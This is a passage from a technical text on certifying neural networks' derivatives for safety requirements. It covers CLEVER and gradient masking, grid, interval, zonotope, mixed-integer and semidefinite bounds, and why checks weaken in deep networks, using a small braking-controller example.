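4. Use the upper end as the Lipschitz constant, and divide the margin by it.

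The steepest sampled point is rarely the steepest point overall, and the third step is meant to correct for this. For nearly every image, a statistical test showed that the fitted curve was consistent with the 500 values. However, the test covers only gradients that the sampling reached.

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with the results of attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes the network give a wrong answer. A true safe distance cannot exceed the size of a successful change. When they measured changes by straight-line distance, the score exceeded that size for at most 4% of the images on two of three large image classifiers. On the third, Inception-v3, the figure was 15% to 25%, depending on which wrong class the attack aimed for. When they instead measured the largest change to any one pixel value, they found no such cases. They note that the excess was usually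 small, which makes CLEVER reasonable for comparing networks, but a certificate has to be right for every image. In 2026, Luo and colleagues still list CLEVER among current estimation methods and describe its result as an approximation.

### Gradient masking

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The counterexample is a network that first rounds its input to fixed levels with a staircase function. The slope is zero on every step, so the sampled gradients are all zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with steep ramps. Samples are less likely to land on a ramp the narrower it is.

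Suppose the braking network's software passes the gap through a staircase function with steps of 0.1, joined by ramps 0.0001 wide. Then ∂y/∂x₂ is zero at 99.9% of gaps, and 100 random test points have about a 90% chance of all missing the ramps. But where the derivative without the staircase is −2, moving the gap by 0.0001 across a ramp changes y by 0.2, twice what the engineers accept for a sensor error of 0.02.

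Goodfellow takes the term "gradient masking" from a 2017 paper by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. The term arose in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes masking as a state in which a network's gradients are useless for finding such inputs, although the inputs still exist. It treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes measuring it.

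Several defences against attacks turned out to rely on masking. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, list three kinds, and the way around each is also useful in a safety check:

- Some defences saturate the final softmax so that its slope vanishes. Differentiating the scores before the softmax avoids this.
- Some distort the function close to each data point. Adding a little random noise to the point before differentiating gets past the distortion.
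- Some add a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2018) replaced such a step by a smooth approximation in the backward pass only.

Weng and colleagues used the third technique to answer Goodfellow. They reduced each colour channel of a 121-layer classifier's input images from 8 bits to 3, which would normally make every gradient zero. In the backward pass, they treated this rounding as if it left the image unchanged. For the wrong class that was easiest to reach, the average CLEVER score was 0.102 with the rounding and 0.142 without it, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

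This answers the objection only if the reviewer knows which step to replace. Goodfellow points out that saturated neurons can also produce zero gradients through numerical rounding, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. The technique is also not enough for R3. On the braking network with the staircase, it would return −2, which passes, even though the real command still jumps by 0.2.

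Comparing outputs for inputs a realistic distance apart works better. Two gaps that differ by 0.02 have a ramp between them about one time in five, so 20 random comparisons have only about a 1% chance of missing every ramp. If the derivatives are tiny but the differences in output are not, the network is masking its gradients.

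## Proving a bound on derivatives over a whole input region

If no random test point fails, a reviewer can bound the share of inputs that can fail. To show that no input fails, the reviewer also needs to know how the network can behave between those points. Zakrzewski's method provides this by bounding how fast the output can grow. Later methods bound the Jacobian itself over a whole box of inputs. Both approaches compute their bounds from the network's weights, so they need no further data.

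### Zakrzewski's grid method

The patent that Zakrzewski filed in 1999 covers the permitted inputs with an evenly spaced grid, runs the network at every grid point and bounds the output in between. Take a network with a single input, and let p and q be neighbouring grid points a distance Δ apart. If K is a Lipschitz constant, the output at an input x between them is at most y(p) + K(x − p), and also at most y(q) + K(q − x). Averaging the two limits gives

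y(x) ≤ (y(p) + y(q))/2 + KΔ/2

The lower limit is the same, but with a minus sign before the last term. With several inputs, Zakrzewski averages over all the corners of the grid cell that contains x.

K comes from the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the patent offers three formulas and recommends using the lowest result. One of them is

K = s (|v₁| ‖w₁‖ + |v₂| ‖w₂‖ + …)

where s is the steepest slope of the activation function (1/4 for the logistic function, 1 for tanh), ‖wₖ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights into neuron k, and vₖ is the weight from that neuron to the output. Each term is the fastest rate at which one neuron can move the output.

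In the braking network, the absolute derivatives add up to at most 9, the value they reach at B. With a grid spacing of 0.1, every input lies within 0.05 of a grid point on each axis, so evaluating the network at the 11 × 11 = 121 grid points determines y everywhere to within 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. That margin is wide for an output that only ranges from 2 to 5, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 91 × 91 = 8,281 points. Multiplying the largest row sums of absolute weights in the three matrices gives a cruder K of 3 × 2 × 3 = 18, which would double the margin.

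The larger problem is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, a spacing of 0.1 needs about 26 billion points. In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) consider the method unsuitable for large problems for this reason.

Zakrzewski's 2001 paper applies the same idea to the error, the difference between the network and the look-up table it replaces, using the growth rates of both. The patent then tightens the error bound with gradients. With one input, the error e satisfies

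e(x) ≤ (e(p) + e(q))/2 + GΔ/2 + K′Δ²/4

where G is the steepest rise of the error into the cell from either end, and K′ limits how fast the derivative of the error can change. The last term shrinks with the square of the spacing, so it soon becomes negligible.

For example, suppose the rippled function g from the first section replaces a table that returns x exactly, and the grid spacing is 0.001. The true error never exceeds 0.01. The growth rates of g and the table are 3 and 1, so the error can grow at a rate of at most 4, and the first method gives a bound of about 0.012. Using gradients, with K′ = 400, lowers the bound to about 0.0102. The bound improves because the error's slope is close to zero in the cells where the error peaks.

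This second step needs smooth activation functions. K′ depends on the second derivative of the activation, which has a finite maximum for the logistic function and tanh. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at its kink, so no finite value of K′ is large enough. The first step needs only K, so it also works for ReLU networks.

Zakrzewski also considers a network that estimates the fuel quantity from noisy sensors. The noise adds K times its maximum size to the margin, and a finer grid can't remove that part. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) extends the Lipschitz approach to multilayer networks built from polynomials.

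The patent also describes bounding each neuron's slope separately in each small grid cell. Most neurons never reach their steepest slope within a cell, so this gives a lower K than a single formula for the whole region. Later methods develop this idea much further.

### Interval bounds on the Jacobian

The Jacobian is a product of fixed weight matrices and activation derivatives that vary with the input. If a reviewer can limit every activation derivative over a box, interval arithmetic will limit the whole product. Singh and colleagues trace this use of intervals back to at least the 1990s. It takes three steps:

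1. Go forwards through the network and find the lowest and highest possible pre-activation of each neuron.
2. Turn each activation derivative into an interval. For a ReLU, it is 1 if the pre-activation is always positive, 0 if it is always negative and [0, 1] if it can have either sign. In the last case, the neuron is unstable.
3. Multiply backwards from the output as in reverse mode, but with intervals in place of numbers. A negative factor swaps the lower and upper limits.

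For the whole region of the braking network, the calculation is:

| Quantity | Limits |
|---|---|
| Pre-activation of 1a | 2 to 5, always on |
| Pre-activation of 1b | −1 to 1, unstable |
| Pre-activation of 2a | 1 to 5, always on |
| Pre-activation of 2b | −1.5 to 0.5, unstable |
| W₃D₂ | (1, [−2, 0]) |
| W₃D₂W₂ | (1, [−5, −1]) |
| W₃D₂W₂D₁ | (1, [−5, 0]) |
| J | ([−3, 2], [−6, −1]) |

The derivative with respect to the gap is at most −1 throughout the region, which proves R2 for every input in it. R1 and R3 remain undecided. The limits −3 and −6 violate them, but sound limits can be wider than the true range, so this alone doesn't show that any input fails.

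The interval [0, 1] for an unstable neuron covers every slope a ReLU can have at its kink, so the proof of R2 doesn't depend on the value the software uses for ReLU′(0).

The same calculation works in forward mode. DeepJ, the tool that Laurel and colleagues built to bound Clarke Jacobians, tracks one interval for each quantity's value and another for its derivative. In their worked example, a small tanh network takes two pixels as inputs, and the image's contrast changes by up to 0.1. The derivative of the first output with respect to contrast lies between −0.01 and 0.19, and that of the second between −0.84 and 0.012. Both intervals extend slightly past zero, so they don't prove that either output only rises or only falls as contrast increases. For a convolutional network with more than 62,000 neurons, DeepJ's median time was 15 seconds for changes in contrast or haze.

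DeepJ can also widen its intervals to allow for rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Without this, a proof strictly applies only to exact arithmetic. Widening the intervals made the analysis take 2.8 to 4.1 times as long and hardly changed the results.

### Splitting the region

Smaller boxes have narrower pre-activation ranges, so fewer neurons are unstable. Splitting both inputs of the braking network at 0.75 gives four boxes:

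| Closing speed | Gap | Neuron 2b | ∂y/∂x₁ | ∂y/∂x₂ | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 | off | 1 to 2 | −2 to −1 | R1, R2, R3 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.75 | off | 1 to 2 | −2 to −1 | R1, R2, R3 |
| 0 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | off | 1 to 2 | −2 to −1 | R1, R2, R3 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | unstable | −3 to 1 | −6 to −2 | R2 |

In the second and third boxes, the pre-activation of neuron 2b reaches zero at one corner. That corner also belongs to the last box, so treating the neuron as off in these two boxes doesn't hide a fault.

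All three requirements now hold everywhere outside the last box, which covers 6.25% of the region. Point B lies in that box and is a counterexample to R1 and R3, so further splitting can't prove them across the whole box, but it can show where the fault lies. Halving both sides of the box proves the requirements in the quarter with the lowest speeds and gaps, shows that every input in the opposite quarter fails, and leaves two quarters undecided. Each further round halves the undecided area, leaving about 0.2% of the region after five rounds. The undecided boxes then form a thin band along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.75, where 2b switches on.

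Sometimes input splitting never succeeds, even though the requirement holds. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) from section 4 equals x, so its slope is always 1. But in any box with zero in its interior, both neurons are unstable, and interval arithmetic only bounds the slope between 0 and 2. Shrinking the box doesn't tighten this bound, so it can't prove a limit of 1.5. The reviewer can split exactly at zero when there is only one input, but with several inputs the kink is usually a slanting line or surface, and some boxes will always straddle it.

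We can fix this by splitting the neuron instead of the input, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. If the first neuron is on, x can't be negative, so the second neuron contributes nothing and the slope is 1. In the braking network, splitting 2b is enough. When 2b is off, the limits on the derivatives are 1 to 2 and −2 to −1, and all three requirements hold. When 2b is on, the output of 1b must be at least 0.75, so 1b is on too and the derivatives are exactly −3 and −6.

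Branch and bound automates this by splitting a case only if its bounds are too loose to decide it. The number of cases can double with each unstable neuron.

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, identify unstable ReLUs as the main source of loose bounds. They replace some of them with straight-line functions and then fine-tune the network. They state that a replacement with a slope of at most 1 cannot raise the local Lipschitz constant, but the function above is a counterexample. If the second ReLU becomes a straight line of slope 1, the function becomes ReLU(x) + x, and its steepest slope rises from 1 to 2. The replacement makes the interval bound more accurate but leaves it at 2. Anyone who alters a network this way has to check the new one from the beginning.

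### Zonotopes and joint bounds

Intervals also lose the connections between quantities. Write a₁ and a₂ for the activation derivatives of 1b and 2b. Since 1a and 2a are always on, the derivatives of the braking network are

∂y/∂x₁ = 2 − q and ∂y/∂x₂ = −1 − q, where q = a₁(1 + 4a₂)

Suppose the engineers add a requirement that braking must increase when the closing speed rises and the gap shrinks at the same rate. This requirement holds if ∂y/∂x₁ − ∂y/∂x₂ is positive, and the difference is always 3 because q cancels. But subtracting the intervals for the two derivatives gives a range from −2 to 8, which includes negative values and so doesn't prove that the requirement holds.

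A zonotope keeps the connection by representing each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Here q lies between 0 and 5, so it becomes 2.5 + 2.5e, where e is a shared unknown. The derivatives are then −0.5 − 2.5e and −3.5 − 2.5e, and subtracting the second from the first gives exactly 3.

Zonotopes handle sums exactly, but products and curved functions need a new unknown to cover the error of a straight-line approximation. Derivative calculations contain two to five times as many of these operations as the original function, according to Singh and colleagues, so the errors build up.

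*Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Qian and colleagues, 2023) reduces this error by bounding several operations together. At every neuron, the chain rule multiplies the activation derivative f′(z) by the derivative r from the later layers. For the logistic function, f′(z) is s(1 − s), where s is the function's output, so f′(z)r contains two multiplications. If z lies between −1 and 1, s lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Treating s and 1 − s as unrelated gives a slope between 0.07 and 0.53, but the true slope is between 0.197 and 0.25.

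Their tool, Pasado, bounds the whole expression f′(z)r in one go:

1. Find the ranges of z and r.
2. Evaluate f′(z)r at evenly spaced points in the rectangle formed by those ranges.
3. Fit a plane Az + Br + C to these values by linear regression.
4. Find D, the largest distance between the plane and the true expression anywhere in the rectangle.
5. Use the plane plus or minus D as the bound, which adds only one new unknown.

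The proof of soundness depends on the fourth step, because the regression alone does not guarantee soundness. For a fixed z, the difference between the expression and the plane is a straight line in r, so its extremes lie at the lowest or highest r. Along each of those two edges, the difference can reach an extreme only at a corner or where f″(z) = A/r. It is therefore enough to check a handful of points instead of the whole rectangle. A similar calculation gives the exact lowest and highest values of f′(z)r, and Pasado uses these wherever they are tighter.

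If z and r both lie between −1 and 1, a fine grid gives a plane close to 0.23r and a D of about 0.035. Multiplying the separate intervals instead would bound the product between −0.53 and 0.53, although its true range is −0.25 to 0.25.

Using Pasado, Laurel and colleagues obtained Lipschitz bounds up to 2,750 times tighter than those of an earlier zonotope method on their largest convolutional network, partly because the earlier bounds had become so loose. For differential equations from climate science, chemistry and finance, the average improvement was 1.31 to 2.81 times. Pasado's chain-rule bound requires an activation with a second derivative, so it suits tanh and logistic networks but not ReLU ones.

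### The Adult income study

Singh and colleagues compare intervals, zonotopes and Pasado on the income network from section 2, which has 87 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 tanh neurons each. They vary five features together around each of 100 test examples and compute 500 derivative bounds for each region size. They count a bound as a proof of monotonicity if it excludes zero.

The region's radius is in standardised units. For working hours, a radius of 0.4 means about five hours either way, so 0.05 means a little over half an hour.

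- From a radius of 0.05, the number of proofs from intervals drops sharply.
- Up to 0.2, zonotopes and Pasado prove similar numbers.
- Between 0.2 and 0.6, the number from zonotopes falls almost to zero, while Pasado's stays high.
- Above 0.6, all three methods fail for most features.

The average runtimes were 0.079 seconds for intervals, 12 seconds for zonotopes and 39 seconds for Pasado.

A rough comparison suggests that intervals are fast enough to make splitting the better choice for small regions, while Pasado is better for larger ones. At a radius of 0.15, dividing each of the five ranges into three gives 243 boxes with a radius of 0.05. At 0.079 seconds each, they would take about 19 seconds, half as long as one Pasado run. At a radius of 0.4, each range needs eight parts to reach the same box radius, which makes 32,768 boxes and would take about 43 minutes.

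A safety reviewer should read the counts with care, because a bound that excludes zero may prove that the score always falls as education rises, which could be the opposite of what is required. If a bound includes zero, it may be loose, or the network may change direction within the region. Between 0.2 and 0.6, Pasado produced proofs where zonotopes failed, so many of the zonotope failures came from loose bounds. Above 0.6, a reviewer can't tell from the counts whether the bounds are loose or the network changes direction.

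### Linear bound propagation

For ReLU networks, a common approach is to bound each neuron by straight-line functions of the neurons before it, and to follow these functions back to the inputs. An unstable ReLU with a pre-activation z between l and u lies on or below the line

u(z − l)/(u − l)

and on or above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Where a neuron's output has a positive coefficient, an upper limit uses the upper line. Where the coefficient is negative, it uses the lower one.

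The pre-activation of 2a in the braking network shows the benefit. It equals the output of 1a minus the output of 1b. Intervals combine the lowest value of 1a, which is 2, with the highest of 1b, which is 1, and get a lower limit of 1. But 1a is lowest at (0, 1) and 1b is highest at (1, 1), so the two never coincide. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line for 1b is 0.5(x₁ + x₂), so

pre-activation of 2a ≥ (2x₁ − x₂ + 3) − 0.5(x₁ + x₂) = 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 3

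This is at least 1.5 in the region, closer to the true minimum of 2. If 2a had a bias of −1.2, intervals would class it as unstable, but the linear bound would show that it is always on.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* extends the method to derivatives by treating the backward pass as a continuation of the network. The new difficulty is bounding the product of an incoming derivative r and an unstable neuron's activation derivative a. An earlier method, RecurJac, replaces this product with a fixed interval in the difficult cases. The newer method bounds it above and below by linear functions of r, so the bounds still depend on r.

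Suppose the derivative r passed back to two neurons lies between −1 and 1. One neuron is unstable, with a slope a between 0 and 1, and the other is always on. If their weights from an input are 1 and −1, the derivative with respect to that input is ar − r. Bounding ar and −r separately with fixed intervals gives an upper limit of 1 + 1 = 2. But ar is at most (r + 1)/2, so ar − r is at most (1 − r)/2, which is at most 1. This is the true maximum, reached when r = −1 and a = 0.

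To bound a Lipschitz constant, the method also places a linear upper bound on each absolute derivative, then adds these bounds up. If time allows, branch and bound tightens the result by splitting neurons. On tiny networks, the bounds were comparable to exact answers, and the method also worked on convolutional networks that earlier methods could not handle. Han and Kim likewise say its bounds are nearly as tight as those of exact methods. Bounds still tend to loosen as a network gets deeper.

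### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program looks for the best value of a quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with a pre-activation z between l and u, let t be the output and let a be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. The constraints that Sidrane and colleagues use are

t ≥ 0, t ≥ z, t ≤ ua, t ≤ z − l(1 − a)

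If a = 1, the constraints force t to equal z. If a = 0, they force t to be 0 and z to be at most 0. At z = 0, a can take either value, so the solver considers both slopes.

The variable a is also the neuron's activation derivative, so a solver can minimise an input-output derivative directly once similar constraints have replaced each product of a and another quantity. In the braking network, it would minimise 2 − a₁(1 + 4a₂). It would return the minimum, −3, as the bound and an input where the derivative has this value as a counterexample.

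Jordan and Dimakis (2020) used mixed-integer programming to compute exact local Lipschitz constants. According to *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, their method is limited to networks with up to tens of neurons. Airbus has also applied mixed-integer programming to monotonicity.

Checking output values is easier than checking derivatives, because it doesn't require the second set of products. Sidrane and colleagues returned to Zakrzewski's problem with a network that estimates the mass of fuel in an aircraft's tank from nine pressure readings and three acceleration readings. The network has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 ReLU neurons. They used a mixed-integer program to bound its error and found worst-case errors of about 15%.

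Their method doesn't need a grid in principle, but the shape of the fuel tank was available only as a look-up table with 7,488 cells, so they solved one problem per cell. This took 1.52 hours on 148 processor cores. They also estimated the largest error from 63,000 random samples for each range of fuel mass, and the estimates were well below the proved bounds. They then ran the original model at the inputs the solver had identified as the worst. The errors there nearly matched the bounds, so random sampling had missed the worst cases. They say the method cannot handle networks with more than a million parameters.

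### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, bounds the Lipschitz constant by considering two inputs at once. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation differs by d between the two inputs and its output differs by h. For ReLU, tanh and the logistic function, the slope is always between 0 and 1, so h lies between 0 and d and

h(d − h) ≥ 0

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative number and adds the results. It searches for the multipliers that give the smallest upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the variables must have no negative eigenvalues.

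The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is small enough to check by hand. Its steepest slope is 1, but multiplying the sizes of its two weight matrices gives √2 × √2 = 2. Let x change by d, and let the outputs of the two neurons change by h₁ and h₂. With both multipliers set to 2,

d² − (h₁ + h₂)² = (d − h₁ + h₂)² + 2h₁(d − h₁) + 2h₂(−d − h₂)

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than d. LipSDP therefore gives the exact constant, 1.

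For a deep network, the matrix becomes very large, and computation time grows steeply enough to be a practical obstacle. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) describes this growth as exponential in depth, which seems too strong, since solvers can generally reach a fixed accuracy in polynomial time. Its method divides the large problem into a series of small ones, roughly one per layer, so that computation time grows in proportion to depth. A faster variant replaces each small problem with a formula and gives somewhat looser bounds.

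LipSDP's constant is global, so it must hold for all possible inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani make it local by calculating the range of slopes each neuron can have in the region. For example, a tanh neuron with a pre-activation between −0.5 and 1 has a slope between 0.42 and 1, and a ReLU that is always on has a slope of exactly 1. In very small regions, their bounds came close to the size of the Jacobian at the centre, as a tight bound should.

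Their method can also bound the effect of chosen inputs on chosen outputs. This matters for R3 because it concerns only the gap, and a constant for both inputs would also have to allow for the closing speed. R1 and R2 need other methods because a Lipschitz constant doesn't give the sign of a derivative.

This method uses balls as regions, whereas safety requirements usually define boxes. The smallest ball containing the braking network's region covers 57% more area. With ten inputs that each run from 0 to 1, the ball has about 250 times the volume of the box, so the bound may depend on inputs that the network will never receive. Covering the box with smaller balls reduces the excess but requires more calculations.

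### Hardness of exact bounds

The exact methods become slow because the problem is computationally hard. Singh and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Xu and Sivaranjani cite a 2018 result by Virmaux and Scaman that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Han and Kim call the local version NP-complete, although this term applies only to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the constant exceeds 5.

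Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network has been proved NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. No such algorithm exists if P ≠ NP, but that remains unproved.

Even if P ≠ NP, exact verification might not take exponential time, because an algorithm can be slower than polynomial time but faster than exponential time. Such an algorithm could still take far too long on a large network.

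All these results concern the worst case over networks of every size, and a particular small network may be easy to check. A hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons has over a million combinations of on and off. But if that is the only hidden layer and the network has only two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 pieces. The derivatives are constant within each piece, so a reviewer can check every piece exactly.

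## Why the check weakens in deeper networks

The braking network has only two hidden layers, and both the point check and the region bound work well on it. In deeper networks, the software can still compute the exact derivative at a point, but that derivative is a less reliable guide to how the network responds nearby. Proved bounds over a region also become looser, sometimes by many orders of magnitude.

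### Vanishing and exploding derivatives

The Jacobian multiplies together the weight matrices and activation derivatives of every layer, so its size can change rapidly with depth. The slope of a logistic neuron never exceeds 0.25, so the slopes in a chain of ten multiply to less than one millionth, before counting the weights. Weights of 4 would offset this only if every pre-activation were zero, where the slope is steepest. If every pre-activation were 2, each slope would be about 0.105, and even with weights of 4 the derivative of the whole chain would be about 0.0002. Derivatives can also grow rapidly with depth. A chain of ten ReLU neurons, all active and with weights of 2, has a derivative of 1,024.

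Wide layers make it harder to predict from the weights how the derivatives change with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani generated random networks with 128 neurons per layer and scaled each weight matrix so that it could stretch a change in its input by a factor of at most 2 to 2.5. At their test point, the size of the Jacobian fell from 0.235 with 5 layers to 0.0015 with 30 and 0.0000063 with 60, although stretches that large could have made it grow. The likely reason is that a matrix reaches its largest stretch in only one direction. A large random matrix stretches a typical direction about half as much, and the neurons that are off remove about half of the squared length, which multiplies the length by about 0.71. Each layer then multiplies a typical change by about 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.71 ≈ 0.8, close to the observed factor of 0.83 per layer.

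A derivative of 0.0000063 easily meets a size limit such as R3. It meets R1 only if its sign is right, and at that size the sign has little practical meaning. If the derivative is small because neurons are saturated, it can also be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes in the input. For example, a neuron that computes the logistic function of 20x − 10 has a slope of 0.0009 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 0.5. Feeding its output into a second neuron of the same kind gives slopes of 0.0000008 and 25 at the same two points. At x = 0 the input seems irrelevant, but raising it to 1 moves the output from almost 0 to almost 1.

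### The growing number of linear pieces

ReLU neurons don't saturate when they are on, but depth affects their derivatives in another way. A network with one input and a single hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons has at most 21 linear pieces, because each neuron adds at most one kink. The same 20 neurons in ten layers of two can produce over a thousand. Let each layer compute

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

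The tent map rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and ten times gives 512. The slope then alternates between 1,024 and −1,024 on 1,024 pieces, each about 0.001 wide. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2014 result by Guido Montúfar and colleagues that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with a network's depth but only polynomially with its width.

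On this network, a sensor error of 0.02 crosses about 20 linear pieces. Extrapolating from the derivative at the starting point gives a change of about 20, but the output always stays between 0 and 1. Even with six layers, each piece is 0.016 wide, so an error of 0.02 always crosses at least one kink.

The braking network is much more predictable. Its derivatives at C are (1, −2). Moving from C to B raises the closing speed by 0.25 and the gap by 0.3, so the predicted change in y is 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35. The actual change is −0.75. The prediction is exact for the first 82% of the way, until neuron 2b switches on.

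### Shattered gradients

The ten-layer example is artificial, but Balduzzi and colleagues found similar behaviour in networks with random weights. Each network had one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in every hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, a plot of the derivative looked like a random walk, in which neighbouring values are similar. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. They call this effect shattering. The test points were 0.4% of the input range apart, which is less than the 2% sensor error that R3 allows for.

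The derivative is a sum over the paths described in section 3 whose neurons are all on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input turns on half the neurons in each layer, and that a quarter of the neurons are on for both of two typical inputs. A neuron that is on for the first input then has an even chance of being on for the second. If all the neurons on a path through L layers are on for the first input, they are all on for the second with probability 1/2ᴸ. This is also the correlation between the two derivatives, which is about 0.001 after ten layers. The formula doesn't apply to inputs that are extremely close together, because they turn on the same neurons.

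Derivatives can shatter without vanishing. If the random weights have a variance of 2/N, where N is the number of neurons per layer, the average squared derivative stays the same at any depth. Each derivative then has a reasonable size but gives almost no information about nearby derivatives. The response to a larger step depends on the average derivative along the way. If the step crosses 25 unrelated slopes, their average is typically about a fifth the size of a single slope and can have either sign.

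In deeper networks, a reviewer can no longer treat a good derivative at one point as evidence about the points around it. Some earlier methods still work. A proof that the derivative is never negative still shows that the output never falls as the input rises. The 3/n rule for clean random points also remains valid, because it doesn't assume that neighbouring inputs behave alike.

These measurements come from untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering, but they leave open how shattering affects training. A reviewer therefore has to measure the effect of shattering on the finished network. At each test point, the reviewer can multiply the derivatives by a realistic input change and compare the result with the actual change in the output. If the two often differ in sign, the requirement is better stated as a limit on output changes over realistic input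 changes.

### Residual connections, normalisation and initialisation

Balduzzi and colleagues also calculated how the correlation between derivatives falls in other designs. The last column of the table gives the value for 100 layers.

| Design | Correlation after L layers | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU network | 1/2ᴸ | practically 0 |
| Residual connections only | (3/4)ᴸ | practically 0 |
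| Residual connections and batch normalisation | falls like 1/√L | 0.1 |
| The same, with each block's contribution scaled by 0.1 | falls like 1/√L, but from a higher level | 0.7 |
| Shortcut and block mixed in fixed proportions chosen for the depth | approaches 1/√e | 0.61 |

A residual connection helps because it adds a route that is open for every input. It isn't enough on its own, and it doubles the average squared derivative at every layer. Batch normalisation slows the loss of correlation because it reduces the contribution of later blocks. The last two designs keep the derivatives similar by making each block change its input only slightly, so each layer also contributes less to the task.

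In a plain network, by contrast, batch normalisation breaks the derivative into many more pieces, although it makes better use of the neurons. Without it, each neuron in layer 50 was either on for every input or off for every input, so that layer was practically linear. Adding batch normalisation made most neurons switch on for about half the inputs.

Another option is to start training from an exactly linear network. Balduzzi and colleagues did this by pairing ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x) and giving the pair opposite weights, since W ReLU(x) − W ReLU(−x) = Wx. The derivatives are then the same at every input until training makes the paired weights diverge. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain networks that started this way performed about as well as residual networks at depths of up to 198 layers. An ordinary ReLU network of that depth did worse than a linear model. These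 results suggest that shattering makes deep networks hard to train, but they don't show how smooth the derivatives are after training.

### Why bounds become looser

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gave a bound of 18 for the braking network, twice the true maximum. The product would be exact only if one input change could produce the worst case in every layer. Neuron 1a moves by its maximum of 3 only when the closing speed rises and the gap shrinks by equal amounts, which leaves 1b unchanged. But neuron 2a changes most when 1a and 1b move by equal amounts in opposite directions.

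Overestimating by a factor of 2 over three layers is tolerable, but the errors multiply across layers. If a bound overestimates every layer by a factor of 1.5, it is too large by a factor of about 3,300 over 20 layers. Residual connections don't prevent this. According to the rules Luo and colleagues list, the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. A block that adds a correction with a constant of 0.5 to its input therefore gets a bound of 1.5, and 20 such blocks get a bound of about 3,300, even if the corrections largely cancel out.

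Interval errors compound in the same way. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), interval arithmetic gave a slope between 0 and 2 instead of exactly 1. Ten copies in a row still have a slope of 1, but the interval runs from 0 to 1,024, and with 20 copies it runs to about a million. Splitting neurons into on and off cases would remove the error, but ten copies contain 20 unstable neurons, which have about a million combinations. Only two of these occur when x isn't zero, and the software has to rule out the others.

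In a real network, unstable neurons also create more unstable neurons. Each one widens the range of values that reaches the next layer, so more pre-activations there can have either sign. Han and Kim report the effect in a convolutional network with 17 million parameters, trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 images. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255, about 17% of the network's neurons were unstable. The network withstood a strong attack on 74% of the images, but a leading verifier with a limit of 300 seconds per image could prove only 0.2% of them safe. That verifier checks classifications, which is easier than bounding derivatives.

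### Measured bounds for 5 to 70 layers

The table shows local Lipschitz bounds over balls of different sizes around the test point, computed with the most accurate version of Xu and Sivaranjani's method on the random networks with 128 neurons per layer.

| | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants | 67 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| Bound, radius 1 | 9.2 | 940,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
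| Bound, radius 0.2 | 1.6 | 85,000 | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Bound, radius 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 0.000029 |
| Bound, radius 0.00032 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 0.0000063 |
| Size of the Jacobian at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 0.0000063 |

In the smallest balls, the bound matches the Jacobian at the centre even with 60 layers, so depth alone doesn't make a bound loose. But between radii of 0.04 and 0.2, the 60-layer bound grows by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁶, probably because few neurons can switch in the smaller ball, while in the larger one, unstable neurons in early layers make later ones unstable. Some of this growth could reflect an increase in the true constant, because the Jacobian at the centre is only a lower limit on it. Searching the ball for steeper points would raise that limit and show how much of the gap remains.

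A second set of tests used up to 70 layers, smooth activation functions and balls of radius 1. These are the results for the network with 70 layers of 120 neurons, which has about a million weights:

| Method | Bound | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | not reported |
| Fastest version, using formulas only | 28 million | 3.4 seconds |
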